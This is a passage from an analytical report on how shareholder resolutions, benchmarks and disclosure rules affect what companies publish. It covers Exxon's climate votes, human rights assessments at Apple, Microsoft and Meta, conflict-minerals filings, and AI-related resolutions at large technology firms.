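In 2025 Exxon introduced a scheme that could strengthen the board's position by letting individual shareholders have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends. A 2026 resolution to request other options, including one for voting against the board, won 23.5% of the vote.

At the same meeting, on May 27, 2026, shareholders approved moving Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where its headquarters have been since 1989. The company argued that Texas legislators and courts knew its business better. ISS and Glass Lewis opposed the move because it could erode shareholders' rights, but 71.3% of votes supported it (Dang and Kumar, 2026, *Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas*). The three directors whom Engine No. 1 had put on the board also backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *In Exxon's Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses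 Proxy Firms*.

Texas lets companies restrict resolutions to shareholders who own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Lessons from ExxonMobil*, 2026). Exxon's proxy statement said that it was not adopting any optional Texas provision that weakened shareholder rights "in connection with" its move to Texas. SMU's *Read the Fine Print* defends this as an unqualified commitment backed by federal anti-fraud rules. However, the statement describes only what Exxon was doing in 2026, and a later board could adopt such a provision.

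ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026) lists only two shareholder resolutions, one on the voting scheme and one on having an independent chair. Neither was about climate change.

### What resolutions achieve at other companies

Few companies have fought climate resolutions as hard as Exxon, and few resolutions have won 62% of the vote. More often, a resolution loses badly at a company that does little to oppose it. The best evidence on those cases comes from *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021), which tests whether companies disclosed more to CDP after shareholders filed environmental resolutions.

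The sample covered 265 large US companies between 2010 and 2016, all of which had received at least one resolution on a social or environmental subject. It contained 1,110 observations, each covering one company in one year. A third of these included at least one environmental resolution.

CDP asked companies about three kinds of climate risk: new regulation, physical damage from events like floods and storms, and other risks, such as harm to reputation. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many kinds it reported. The average score was 2.2.

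Because companies that receive many resolutions differ in other ways from those that receive few, Flammer and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years. They also adjusted for trends that affected all companies and for changes in size, profits and debt. They found that one more environmental resolution raised a company's score the following year by about 0.10, or 4.6% of the average score.

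This effect is small. Suppose 100 such companies each receive one extra resolution. Beforehand, they report about 220 kinds of risk in total, out of a possible 300. A year later, they report about 230. If no company adds more than one, only ten of the 100 have added any. But filing also costs little, and most of these resolutions lost, so even this small effect may be worth the cost.

Shareholders might pick companies that were about to disclose more anyway. To account for this, the researchers looked at "waves", in which one investor files the same resolution at five or more companies in a season. Such an investor is working through its whole portfolio, so its choice should have little to do with any one company's plans. Using only the resolutions that these waves explain, they estimated a rise of 0.35, more than three times the earlier estimate.

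That supports the view that resolutions cause disclosure, but the exact number is less reliable because waves reached companies in only about 4% of the observations, or roughly 41. An investor running a wave may also write to and meet with the same companies, in which case the number reflects the effect of the whole campaign and not just the resolution.

The rise seemed to depend on who filed the resolution, though the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, according to the paper's notes. It was 0.12 for resolutions from institutions such as pension funds and asset managers, and 0.15 for institutions that hold shares for a long time. It was 0.06 for individuals, unions and religious groups, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no rise for short-term institutions. This pattern fits what happened at Exxon, where a pension fund succeeded after nuns and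 friars had failed for decades.

Flammer and colleagues also found that, in the 21 days around CDP's release of companies' answers, the share prices of companies that disclosed after a resolution rose about 1% more than standard models predicted. They warn that disclosure may not have caused the gain, since companies with good news may be more willing to share it. Companies that disclosed without a resolution gained about as much, so the resolutions don't seem to have affected how investors reacted.

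The study's biggest limitation is its score, which counts how many kinds of risk a company mentioned, so a bland paragraph scores as high as a careful analysis. A company that already reported all three kinds could not score higher, however much more it revealed. The study also did not measure whether companies later polluted less.

The evidence that resolutions improve conduct is weaker. David, Bloom and Hillman (2007), in *Investor activism, managerial responsiveness, and corporate social performance*, found that large US companies tended to perform worse on social measures after shareholders filed social resolutions. They suggested that managers resisted the pressure with resources that could have gone into improvements. Alternatively, shareholders may target companies that are already getting worse. Doda and colleagues also found only a weak link between carbon management and emissions.

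### Counting successes

The success rate of climate resolutions depends heavily on whether concessions from the company count as well as winning votes. Inside Climate News found 113 such resolutions at Exxon, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, and none passed. Thirty never reached a vote, because the filers withdrew them or the companies got permission to exclude them. If all 30 had ended in a concession, the success rate would be 27%, but the true rate must be well below that because the excluded resolutions were defeats.

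Negotiated withdrawals matter more at companies that are willing to bargain. The New York fund filed its 2°C resolution at Exxon and eight other energy companies for 2018. At least four of the nine, including Duke Energy, Dominion Energy and DTE Energy, agreed to produce an analysis before any vote, so a tally of votes would leave them out.

A tally that includes withdrawn resolutions can overstate success, because it counts companies' promises. It would include Exxon's December 2017 agreement, even though the fund that negotiated it found the resulting report too thin. ICCR's count of agreements for 2026, equal to 13% of its members' resolutions on all subjects, has the same weakness.

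### Why support has fallen

No environmental resolution won a majority at a US company in 2025, and none had in 2026 when Zepralka and colleagues reviewed the season. The number filed fell from 182 in 2024 to 138 in 2025 and 97 in 2026.

Zepralka and colleagues mostly blame politics and regulation. The Trump administration opposes environmental and social resolutions and has pressured the proxy advisers that used to recommend some of them. In February 2025 SEC staff also changed their guidance on ownership filings, and a large fund that presses a company too hard may now have to report its holdings in much more detail. As a result, some of the biggest investors became more cautious in their dealings with companies, and perhaps in their voting too.

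The decline started before these events, though they can help explain the last two years. Every climate resolution at Exxon and Chevron failed in 2023, in sharp contrast to the previous two years, according to S&P Global. Joe Biden was still president then, and SEC staff were applying the looser standard for social issues.

Average support may also have fallen because the resolutions became more demanding. Investors have long been more willing to ask Exxon for information than to tell it what to do, as the two votes of 2016 showed. Support for requests for information also fell less in later years. A resolution on methane reporting won 38.7% at Exxon in 2017, and the company's most popular climate resolution in 2023, also on methane reporting, won 36.4%. If filers moved from requesting reports to requesting targets, average support would fall even if no investor changed its mind.

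But some investors clearly did change their minds. Support for Paris-aligned targets at Exxon dropped from 28% to about 10% in one year, although the request was similar. Oil companies had just made record profits after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made it harder to argue that their business model was failing. Republican politicians were also attacking large asset managers for their climate votes. Both happened at about the same time, so the voting figures alone don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

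Companies may for a while have conceded the reasonable requests in private, leaving only the weaker ones to reach a vote. This explanation is more flattering to the filers, but it does not fit 2026, when withdrawals also fell sharply.

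## Human rights resolutions, benchmarks and supply chain questions

Human rights demands are often more awkward for companies than demands for emissions data. An oil company can report its emissions without admitting to anything illegal, but a truthful answer about human rights may show that a company, its suppliers or its customers hurt particular people. In response to such demands, Apple published a policy, Microsoft published a full outside assessment, and Meta published four pages about an assessment that it did not release.

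### Apple's policy

In 2017 Apple removed virtual private network apps, which people use to get around internet censorship, from its Chinese app store. Shareholder resolutions on freedom of expression at Apple in 2016 and 2018 won less than 10% of the vote, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. For the February 2020 meeting, the campaign group SumOfUs organised a resolution asking Apple to report whether it had "publicly committed to respect freedom of expression as a human right". Apple tried and failed to block it. ISS and Glass Lewis backed the resolution, according to SumOfUs (2020), and it won 40.6% of the vote, as Nellis (2020) reported in *Apple shareholders defeat proposal over Chinese app removal policies*.

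Experts quoted in Reuters' *Apple vote sounds 'warning' over China app takedowns* thought this was enough to make Apple respond. Apple did respond on September 4, 2020, by publishing a human rights policy that its board had approved. *Apple introduces new human rights policy after criticism of censorship in China* (McGregor, 2020) noted that shareholders had until the next day to file resolutions for the 2021 meeting. Exxon had made its 2017 concession three days before the same kind of deadline. Both companies seem to have wanted to avoid a second vote.

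The policy met the easiest part of SumOfUs's request, which also sought annual reports and more openness about how Apple handled Chinese requests to restrict apps. Nobody can learn from a commitment to free expression how many apps Apple removed, or why. In a later resolution that cites the new policy, shareholders still complained of a "lack of transparency on policies and practices", according to ICCR's *Freedom of Expression / Curbs on VPNs*. In another resolution, shareholders asked for the number and categories of apps removed because of government requests. It won 31.73% of the vote, according to PRI's *Transparency Reports*, an entry in a database run by a UN-backed investor network. Shareholders filed the same request again but withdrew it before a vote.

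### Microsoft's assessment

In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a resolution asking Microsoft to find out whether its products were harming people, especially Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. The order was worried about Microsoft's work for the New York police, the immigration authorities and the military. It had help from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which represents religious investors, and from Open MIC, which organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies. In October Microsoft agreed to commission and publish an independent assessment, and the order withdrew the resolution. Similar requests to Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Alphabet had not succeeded by then, according to GeekWire.

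Microsoft hired and paid the US law firm Foley Hoag to do the assessment, and named the firm to the investors when it announced the deal (Fortune, 2021). The firm says it kept its independence over the research, interviews and content. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023) came out in full in June 2023, about six months late.

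The assessors interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven senior Microsoft executives. They used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of non-binding standards from 2011 that distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being "directly linked" to it through a business relationship. A company should help to put right any harm it causes or contributes to, but if it is only linked to the harm, it should try to prevent or reduce it and doesn't have to compensate anyone.

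Smith and colleagues found no evidence that Microsoft caused harm. They argued that the company was less responsible for discriminatory policing or surveillance because it usually supplied only a platform on which others built their own software. Microsoft's connection was closer where its consultants had helped develop a product, as they had for the New York police. The assessors also reported that civil society groups thought the company disclosed too little about how it designed and deployed its products.

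Two exclusions limited what the assessors could find. The assessment left out the military, which the resolution had expressly asked about, because Microsoft's executives said including it would make the assessment too broad. Many of the roughly twenty civil society representatives consulted about this were disappointed. The assessors also read none of Microsoft's contracts with government agencies, because the company and its customers considered them confidential and there were too many to review. They therefore judged Microsoft's responsibility for its customers' actions without seeing what it had agreed to do for them.

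Open MIC, which helped write the resolution, called the results "extremely disappointing". In *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, it objected that the assessors had ignored UN guidance written for technology companies. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to harm if its decisions about design, sales or oversight make the harm more likely, even if a customer does the damage. The assessors had compared cloud services to the parts of a bridge or the paper in a book. Open MIC makes a good case, because a cloud provider, unlike a paper supplier, keeps running its customers' systems after the sale.

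One of Foley Hoag's 23 recommendations was that Microsoft consider assessing its military business. Two years later there was no public sign that it had done so, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a briefing by shareholders campaigning for a new resolution. By then journalists had reported that Israel's military was using Microsoft's technology in its Gaza offensive. Microsoft commissioned a review and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people. Microsoft did not publish the full report or name the outside firm involved. In August, reporters alleged that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A second review found evidence to support this, and in September Microsoft restricted the military's use of some services.

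The 2023 assessment could not have found this, because it covered only US police and immigration agencies. Its readers could at least see that it left out military customers, whereas nobody outside Microsoft could see what the May 2025 review had left out. On December 8, 2026, shareholders will vote on a resolution that the same religious order filed about how well the company detects such misuse.

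### Meta's summary

In late 2019 Facebook, now Meta, also hired Foley Hoag to assess its effects on human rights in India, where critics had accused it of letting hate speech and incitement to violence spread. The firm interviewed 40 campaigners, academics and journalists, according to Access Now. By January 2022 the company had still published nothing from the assessment, and human rights groups wrote to complain. The Wall Street Journal had reported fears that Facebook was narrowing the assessment by raising technical objections and demanding more data, as JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) recounts.

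That July, Meta included its own four-page summary of the assessment in its first human rights report. Meta acknowledged a risk that people would use its platforms to incite hatred, and mentioned that Foley Hoag had made recommendations but did not disclose them. The most serious allegation was that Meta was lenient towards hateful posts that favoured India's ruling party, to protect its business there. The summary's only comment on this allegation was that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed", as Time reported. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether Foley Hoag lacked the evidence or Meta had excluded the question from the assessment.

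Meta told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish anything more. The people who had given interviews did not get to see the findings either. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Meta's 1st Annual Human Rights Report Wrongs Humans of India* says the company had published more about its earlier assessments of other countries.

The same law firm did both assessments, so the choice of firm can't explain why the public saw so much more of Microsoft's. Before the work began, Microsoft had promised to publish, and the shareholders withdrew their resolution in exchange. The groups pressing Meta appear to have had no such agreement. Meta may also have had more to fear, since it was writing about a government that could punish its local staff.

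### Putting allegations to companies

Few campaigners have the shares or patience to file a shareholder resolution. Since 2005, the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit formerly called the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, has offered them another way to get an answer. When a civil society group accuses a company of abuse and the company hasn't responded in public, the centre invites the company to reply. Staff follow up with messages and phone calls to people at different levels of the company. The centre then posts the allegation and the reply together, or records that the company did not respond.

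Kamminga's *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* covers the 1,877 requests that the centre made between 2005 and January 2014. Companies answered 70% of them. Kamminga, a former trustee of the centre, argues that silence must be deliberate because the staff chase replies so persistently. The response rate was 93% for companies based in Sweden and South Africa but only about 40% for those in China, India and Russia. Shell answered 91% of its 34 requests and Microsoft answered nine of its 12. Apple answered only four of 12, many of which concerned conditions at its suppliers' factories.

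Companies that had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct, answered 88% of requests. The rate for all other companies was about 66%, calculated from Kamminga's totals. Joining may have made companies more responsive, but responsive companies may also be more willing to join.

The centre's own figure for the response rate has fallen since then. An older version of its *Company Response Mechanism* page gives an all-time rate of 63%, with 9,326 responses tracked. The current version gives an average of 43%, with 13,526. If both rates cover the whole period since 2005 and both totals count actual replies, companies answered only about a quarter of the requests made between the two versions. The rate could have fallen that steeply, especially if the centre now writes to more obscure companies. But the centre may also have changed its method, for example by averaging each company's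 own rate, which would give a company that ignored a single letter as much weight as Shell.

HuffPost's *The Alchemy of Business and Human Rights (Part IV)* points out that the centre doesn't require replies to meet any standard, so a flat denial counts as a reply just as a detailed investigation does. Kamminga worried that publishing response rates would simply encourage public relations departments to send more form letters. Still, persistence sometimes works. China National Petroleum Company ignored six reports about abuses linked to gas and pipeline projects in Myanmar, then sent a detailed response to the seventh.

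The process works best when the question is narrow and the company has to take a side. In 2012 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was fighting a proposed rule on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The centre asked 11 electronics and car companies with ties to the chamber about its lobbying. Seven replied, and the centre publicised that the other four had not. Microsoft, General Electric and Motorola Solutions distanced themselves from the chamber's position, and the SEC adopted the rule soon afterwards. Kamminga credits the centre with making this possible, but that gives it too much credit, because Congress had already ordered the SEC in 2010 to write the rule.

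### Scoring what companies publish

Benchmarks can score companies that don't answer questions, because they use what a company has already made public. Researchers for the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark read a company's documents, mark them against a list of requirements based on the UN Guiding Principles, and send the company a draft. The company can correct mistakes and supply more evidence before its score comes out. The benchmark has covered 244 large companies in farming and food, clothing, mining and oil, electronics, and car making.

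Its publisher compared each company's first score with its latest in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024), using only the 96 requirements that had stayed much the same between 2018 and 2023. Some 64% of companies had improved, though about half of those had improved by no more than ten percentage points. The average results show where the progress came from:

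| Area | Share of requirements met | Change since first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 points |
| Managing human rights day to day | 30% | +7 points |
| Complaints and remedies | 28% | +6 points |
| Finding and dealing with risks | 25% | +4 points |
| Board oversight | 21% | +7 points |
| Practices that prevent harm | 15% | +4 points |

Companies did worst on the practices that matter most to workers, such as paying suppliers on time and not changing orders at the last minute. They met 12% of the requirements on purchasing, up one percentage point. More companies now identify human rights risks in their supply chains, but the share that could show they had acted on the most serious ones stayed at 16%. The share of companies whose suppliers' workers could use a complaint procedure rose from 48% to 68%, while the share explaining how users had helped to design or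 improve the procedure fell from 8% to 6%.

Like CDP's grades, these scores measure disclosure, so some of the gap between policies and practices may come from incomplete reporting. But companies have good reason to advertise good practices, so it seems unlikely that many are hiding them.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's KnowTheChain benchmark scores companies on their efforts against forced labour. Cole (2026), in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*, reports that US companies averaged 17 out of 100 in KnowTheChain's 2026 assessment of 45 food and drink companies. They led the field on commitments and governance but fell below the global average on purchasing and on remedies for workers. In the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, US companies averaged 34.1 out of 100 for finding and dealing with risks, compared with 51.8 for companies in five European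 countries. Both benchmarks have changed their scoring, with KnowTheChain now giving more weight to practice, so their scores are as hard to compare over time as CDP's.

Ranking Digital Rights does similar work for internet and telecoms companies, scoring their published policies on privacy and freedom of expression. Access Now thanked Ranking Digital Rights, SumOfUs and the Business and Human Rights Centre for their part in the Apple campaign. Shareholders can use a scorecard to choose a target company and see what it has failed to disclose, even if the company ignores its score.

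There is little evidence that scoring by itself changes what companies do. The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that 90% of the fastest-improving companies had responded to its researchers at least twice, but it doesn't give the share for the others. It also found that companies improved 15% faster if investors had contacted them about human rights through an organised alliance. This is a small difference, equivalent to gaining about seven points instead of six. Investors also chose which companies to contact, so the comparison has the same weakness as CDP's figures on its letters to silent companies. Every company in the benchmark gets a score, so there is no unscored group to compare them with.

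The evidence for legislation is stronger. In countries that require companies to look for and address human rights risks, the share of companies acting on supply chain risks rose by 11 percentage points to 29%, while in other countries it fell to 14%. Companies in France and Germany might have improved without the laws, and some may only have started publishing what they already did. But the gap widened over time, which a long-standing difference in business culture wouldn't explain.

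### Conflict minerals: a question list backed by law

The mineral rule that the US Chamber of Commerce opposed is an example of a compulsory question list. Armed groups in eastern Congo make money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics and many other products. Congress hoped that making companies trace these "conflict minerals" would cut off some of the money. Since 2014, US-listed companies whose products need any of these minerals have had to report to the SEC each year.

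A company must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether its minerals came from Congo or a neighbouring country. If it has reason to think they might have, it must investigate their source and the chain of businesses that handled them, then publish a report. Most companies start by sending their suppliers a standard form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. The suppliers pass the questions to their own suppliers until someone can name the smelter that processed the metal. There are relatively few smelters, so the company can check the names against a list of those that have passed an audit.

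GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023. It estimated that 95% of the companies that filed had surveyed their suppliers, and that 93% of those had used the template. An estimated 94% of all filers went on to investigate where their minerals came from.

But in 2023, 62% of the companies that investigated still could not say whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The figure was 67% in 2015, according to GAO (2016), and 53% in 2022. Each estimate could be off by up to ten points, so there is no clear improvement since 2015. A larger share of companies investigated in 2023 than in 2015, when 79% did. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all filers that investigated and still didn't know, which was about 53% in 2015 and 58% in 2023.

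Many suppliers don't have the information needed to complete the form, or won't share it. A large manufacturer may have a thousand suppliers, several steps removed from any smelter. Some suppliers list every smelter used for any of their products, so the customer can't tell which ones processed its own metal. In 2023 an estimated 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate replies. Smelters treat the countries they buy from as a commercial secret, and some auditors protect it by publishing one combined list of countries for all the smelters they check. Smuggling can make even complete records wrong. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tracing scheme had tagged minerals from mines occupied by armed groups as coming from approved mines.

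Even fewer companies could answer the question that Congress cared about most, which was whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2015, about 97% of those that investigated could not say. By 2023, 15% could, and all of those in GAO's sample reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups.

The SEC's guidance gives companies little reason to investigate further. A company has to pay for an independent audit only if it labels its products "DRC conflict free". None of the companies in the sample used the label, and only seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit. In 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the investigation, and that statement still stood in 2026. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, partly because of mergers. Some in the industry think filings also fell because companies no longer expected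 penalties.

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It found that violence had spread around small gold mines, perhaps because armed groups turned to gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and many things besides the rule affect a war. Experts told GAO that the rule had made companies track their supplies better and had drawn attention to the problem, though these gains are much smaller than the ones Congress wanted.

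### Why findings are harder to get than policies

A company can write a policy in a few weeks without investigating anything. A policy describes what the company intends to do, so it rarely gives anyone grounds to sue over what has already happened. Findings about harm take longer to produce and are riskier to publish. Companies have mainly given three reasons for withholding these findings, and critics could do more about some than others.

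Litigation is probably the most important reason, though companies seldom cite it openly. If an assessor concludes that a company contributed to abuse, victims can quote the conclusion in court, and under the UN Guiding Principles the company should also help remedy the harm. ARTICLE 19's *Meta* records that Meta attached a disclaimer to its India summary stating that publication "cannot be construed as admission" of anything Foley Hoag had found. Removing a few names from a report would not solve this problem, because the conclusion itself creates the risk.

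A Meta spokesperson told Time that the company had to weigh publication against "legitimate security concerns". Meta did not explain these concerns in detail, but Access Now suggested that an assessment like this could expose Meta's staff to legal action or government retaliation. People who speak to assessors may also be in danger. These concerns are serious, but they justify withholding only names and details, not almost everything, as Meta did. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, proposed a redacted version and asked Meta to have future assessments written so that it could publish them in full. Foley Hoag used a workable method at Microsoft, keeping individual interviewees anonymous and naming their organisations only with permission.

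Confidentiality was an issue both at Microsoft and in the mineral trade. A customer may have good reasons for not wanting its contract published, but an assessor could still read the contract under a duty of secrecy and report only general conclusions. The assessors at Microsoft did not read the contracts. Confidentiality makes findings less reliable only when it keeps information from the investigator, and not just from the public.

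Sometimes a company has no finding to withhold. Most companies that investigated where their minerals came from did not find out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the Guardian had uncovered information about the Israeli military that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The shareholders' 2025 briefing responds that the newspaper relied partly on Microsoft's internal documents, which the first review could have examined.

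A frontier developer faces many of the same incentives. It can publish a safety framework without admitting to any failure, but a detailed account of an incident may expose it to lawsuits, reveal a customer's data or show an attacker what to try next.

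## AI resolutions at Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

Until 2026 the public could not buy shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, so investors who wanted to file a resolution about AI had to file it at technology companies that were already listed. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, train frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apple builds AI into its phones and computers. Shareholders have asked these companies about false information, training data, jobs, electricity, water and profits, but do not seem to have asked whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

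### Early votes at Microsoft and Apple

In December 2023, a resolution from Arjuna Capital, the investment firm that Exxon sued in January 2024, won a respectable share of the vote at Microsoft, about 21%. It asked the company to report on the risks of misinformation that people create or spread with generative AI, what it would do about those risks, and how it would measure whether its efforts worked.

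Five months later Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, which described how it builds AI products and decides whether to release them. Microsoft had already promised an annual report in July 2023, when it and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, so the vote influenced at most what went into the report. Anyone matching votes with later disclosures would still count the report as a success for Arjuna.

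At Apple's meeting in February 2024, the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, asked the company to report on how it used AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The unions were worried about discrimination in hiring and about job losses. SEC staff refused to let Apple exclude the resolution, and the board then argued that such a report could reveal Apple's plans to competitors. The resolution won 37.5% of the vote, which is very high for a first attempt.

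That June, Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence and published four short principles for developing them, including "design with care". These were ethical guidelines of a sort, though "design with care" is so vague that it is hard to imagine what would clearly violate it. The principles covered only the products Apple sells, while the unions had asked about its own operations. The vote may have made no difference, since Apple was launching its first big generative AI product and had reason to publish some principles anyway.

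### What shareholders ask for

The filers have little in common politically. Unions, Catholic orders, Canadian pension investors and conservative campaigners have all filed AI resolutions at these companies, sometimes for the same meeting. The table below gives examples. Most of its 2026 results come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

| Subject | Company and year | Vote |
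|---|---|---|
| Use of AI and ethical guidelines | Apple, 2024 | 37.5% |
| Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Microsoft, 2025 | over 26% |
| Misinformation | Microsoft, 2023 | 21% |
| Misinformation | Alphabet, 2026 | 9.3% |
| Effect of data centres on climate targets | Amazon, 2026 | 18.4% |
| Effect of data centres on climate targets | Alphabet, 2026 | 7.4% |
| Effect of data centres on climate targets | Meta, 2026 | 6.9% |
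| Training data | Alphabet, 2026 | 12.3% |
| Training data | Meta, 2026 | 10.2% |
| Board oversight of AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 3.7% |
| Water use | Alphabet, 2026 | 1.5% |
| Bias against religious or political views | Microsoft, 2025 | 0.7% |
| Discrimination by generative AI | Alphabet, 2025 | 0.5% |

Glass Lewis also lists a 2026 resolution asking Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers. It reports support of 0.001%, which is so low that it may be a mistake for 0.1%.

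The subject of a resolution seems to matter more than who files it. The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that got Goldman Sachs to drop its diversity criteria, filed the training data resolutions. They ask companies to report on the risks of using personal, copyrighted or confidential material to train AI, and on how they measure their efforts to reduce those risks. The group's 2025 resolution at Microsoft closely follows Arjuna's wording, with training data in place of misinformation. Its 2026 resolution at Alphabet won more votes than any other AI resolution there that year. The request about bias against religious and political views won only 0.69%, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Lawsuits over privacy and copyright can cost a company a lot of money whatever its shareholders' politics.

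None of the requests in the table is for the results of dangerous-capability tests, an estimate of the risk of losing control of a model, or an account of how a safety framework has worked. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* summarises research by the proxy adviser ISS and lists thirteen subjects that shareholders raised at US companies between 2022 and mid-2025. The list, which is not exhaustive, ranges from child safety to water management but includes none of these three. It does include "weapons development", but at Microsoft this meant the company's work for the military, not whether a stranger could use a model to make a pathogen.

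The most likely explanation is that filers ask about issues they already care about. Unions ask about jobs, climate investors about electricity, and religious orders about human rights. The organisations most worried about catastrophic risks from AI have mostly worked through research, lobbying and public letters, and few of them manage a share portfolio.

The Microsoft resolution on customer misuse comes closest to a safety question because it concerns whether a safeguard works. The version for the December 2026 meeting, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, requests a report on how effective the company's checks are in "preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of its AI and cloud products. GeekWire reported that the 2025 version was one of two human rights resolutions that won more than a quarter of the vote, far more than the other four on the ballot.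 Glass Lewis thinks investors rarely override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem. These filers had identified one, and could point to specific press reports about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud.

Just before Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, a coalition of investors managing $1.15 trillion was also pressing the company to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and the world's largest sovereign wealth fund supported the effort, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

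### How the boards reply

Boards nearly always answer that they already do enough. Microsoft's board opposed all six resolutions that shareholders rejected in December 2024, three of them on AI risks, by citing existing programmes and safeguards, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. Alphabet's board opposed all ten resolutions on its 2026 ballot. Its replies, in the *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), contain some real information, although little of it is what the filers asked for.

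Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI. It cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that Google's Gemini model repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Alphabet replied that one of its teams had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad behaviour from its models. It did not say how many had found a problem or respond to the 17% figure.

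In the same reply to a question about misinformation, Alphabet told shareholders that Gemini 3 had undergone "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date", and that the company worked with independent evaluators including Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether AI models deceive people. Alphabet did not say what Apollo had found.

Alphabet gave the National Legal and Policy Center a vaguer answer on training data. The company described an "auditable" internal record of where each model's data came from and how the company used it, but did not offer to let anyone outside the company audit the record. The Center had also asked in its resolution how Alphabet measures whether its precautions work, and Alphabet gave no measure in its reply.

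In the third AI resolution, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), acting for a Canadian church pension plan, asked Alphabet to add AI to the written duties of the board's audit committee. SHARE complained that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the duties of two board committees. The board answered that all the directors oversee AI together, and that a new Risk and Compliance Committee, established that month, covers AI risks "as needed". The new committee met once in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company.

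That analysis suggests that SHARE's resolution was the only one that "moved the company", because Alphabet created the committee before the vote, but the dates do not support this. SHARE's text criticises changes that Alphabet made in October 2025, so SHARE must have written it after the committee existed. Alphabet had agreed to set up a risk and compliance committee earlier in 2025, to settle a lawsuit in which shareholders blamed its directors for antitrust violations. The lawsuit changed how the board works, which a resolution with 3.7% of the vote could hardly have done.

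### Looking for a disclosure that a resolution caused

It is hard to find a clear case at these five companies in which an AI resolution led to a new disclosure. Microsoft's report and Apple's principles both have other likely explanations. Alphabet was already reporting before these resolutions, having published AI principles since 2018 and yearly reports on them since 2019. It now cites those reports as a reason to reject requests for more disclosure.

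Filers may have won some concessions that are not public by negotiating with a company and then withdrawing their resolution. They withdrew three of the twelve resolutions that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, but Glass Lewis does not give the subjects of the three or say whether Amazon offered concessions. The known AI agreements, such as the loosely worded ones at Equifax and CVS Health, are at other kinds of company. No known AI agreement at the five technology companies is as firm as Microsoft's 2021 agreement on a human rights assessment.

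Resolutions may also have made the companies' regular reports somewhat fuller, since the employees who draft them would know which questions shareholders asked the year before. Outsiders would not be able to detect this influence.

### Why support has fallen

According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, while the number of resolutions rose, reaching double digits for the first time in 2026.

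The fall in 2026 owes much to new, unpopular requests. Four requests from 2025 returned to the ballot in 2026, and their results hardly changed:

| Request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and climate targets, Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Training data, Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Training data, Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Climate goals, Alphabet | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The average for these four fell by about 0.6 percentage points, while the average for all AI resolutions fell by 2.2 points. Most of the difference comes from requests such as those on water use at Alphabet, which won 1.5% support, and for a workers' council at Amazon, which won almost none.

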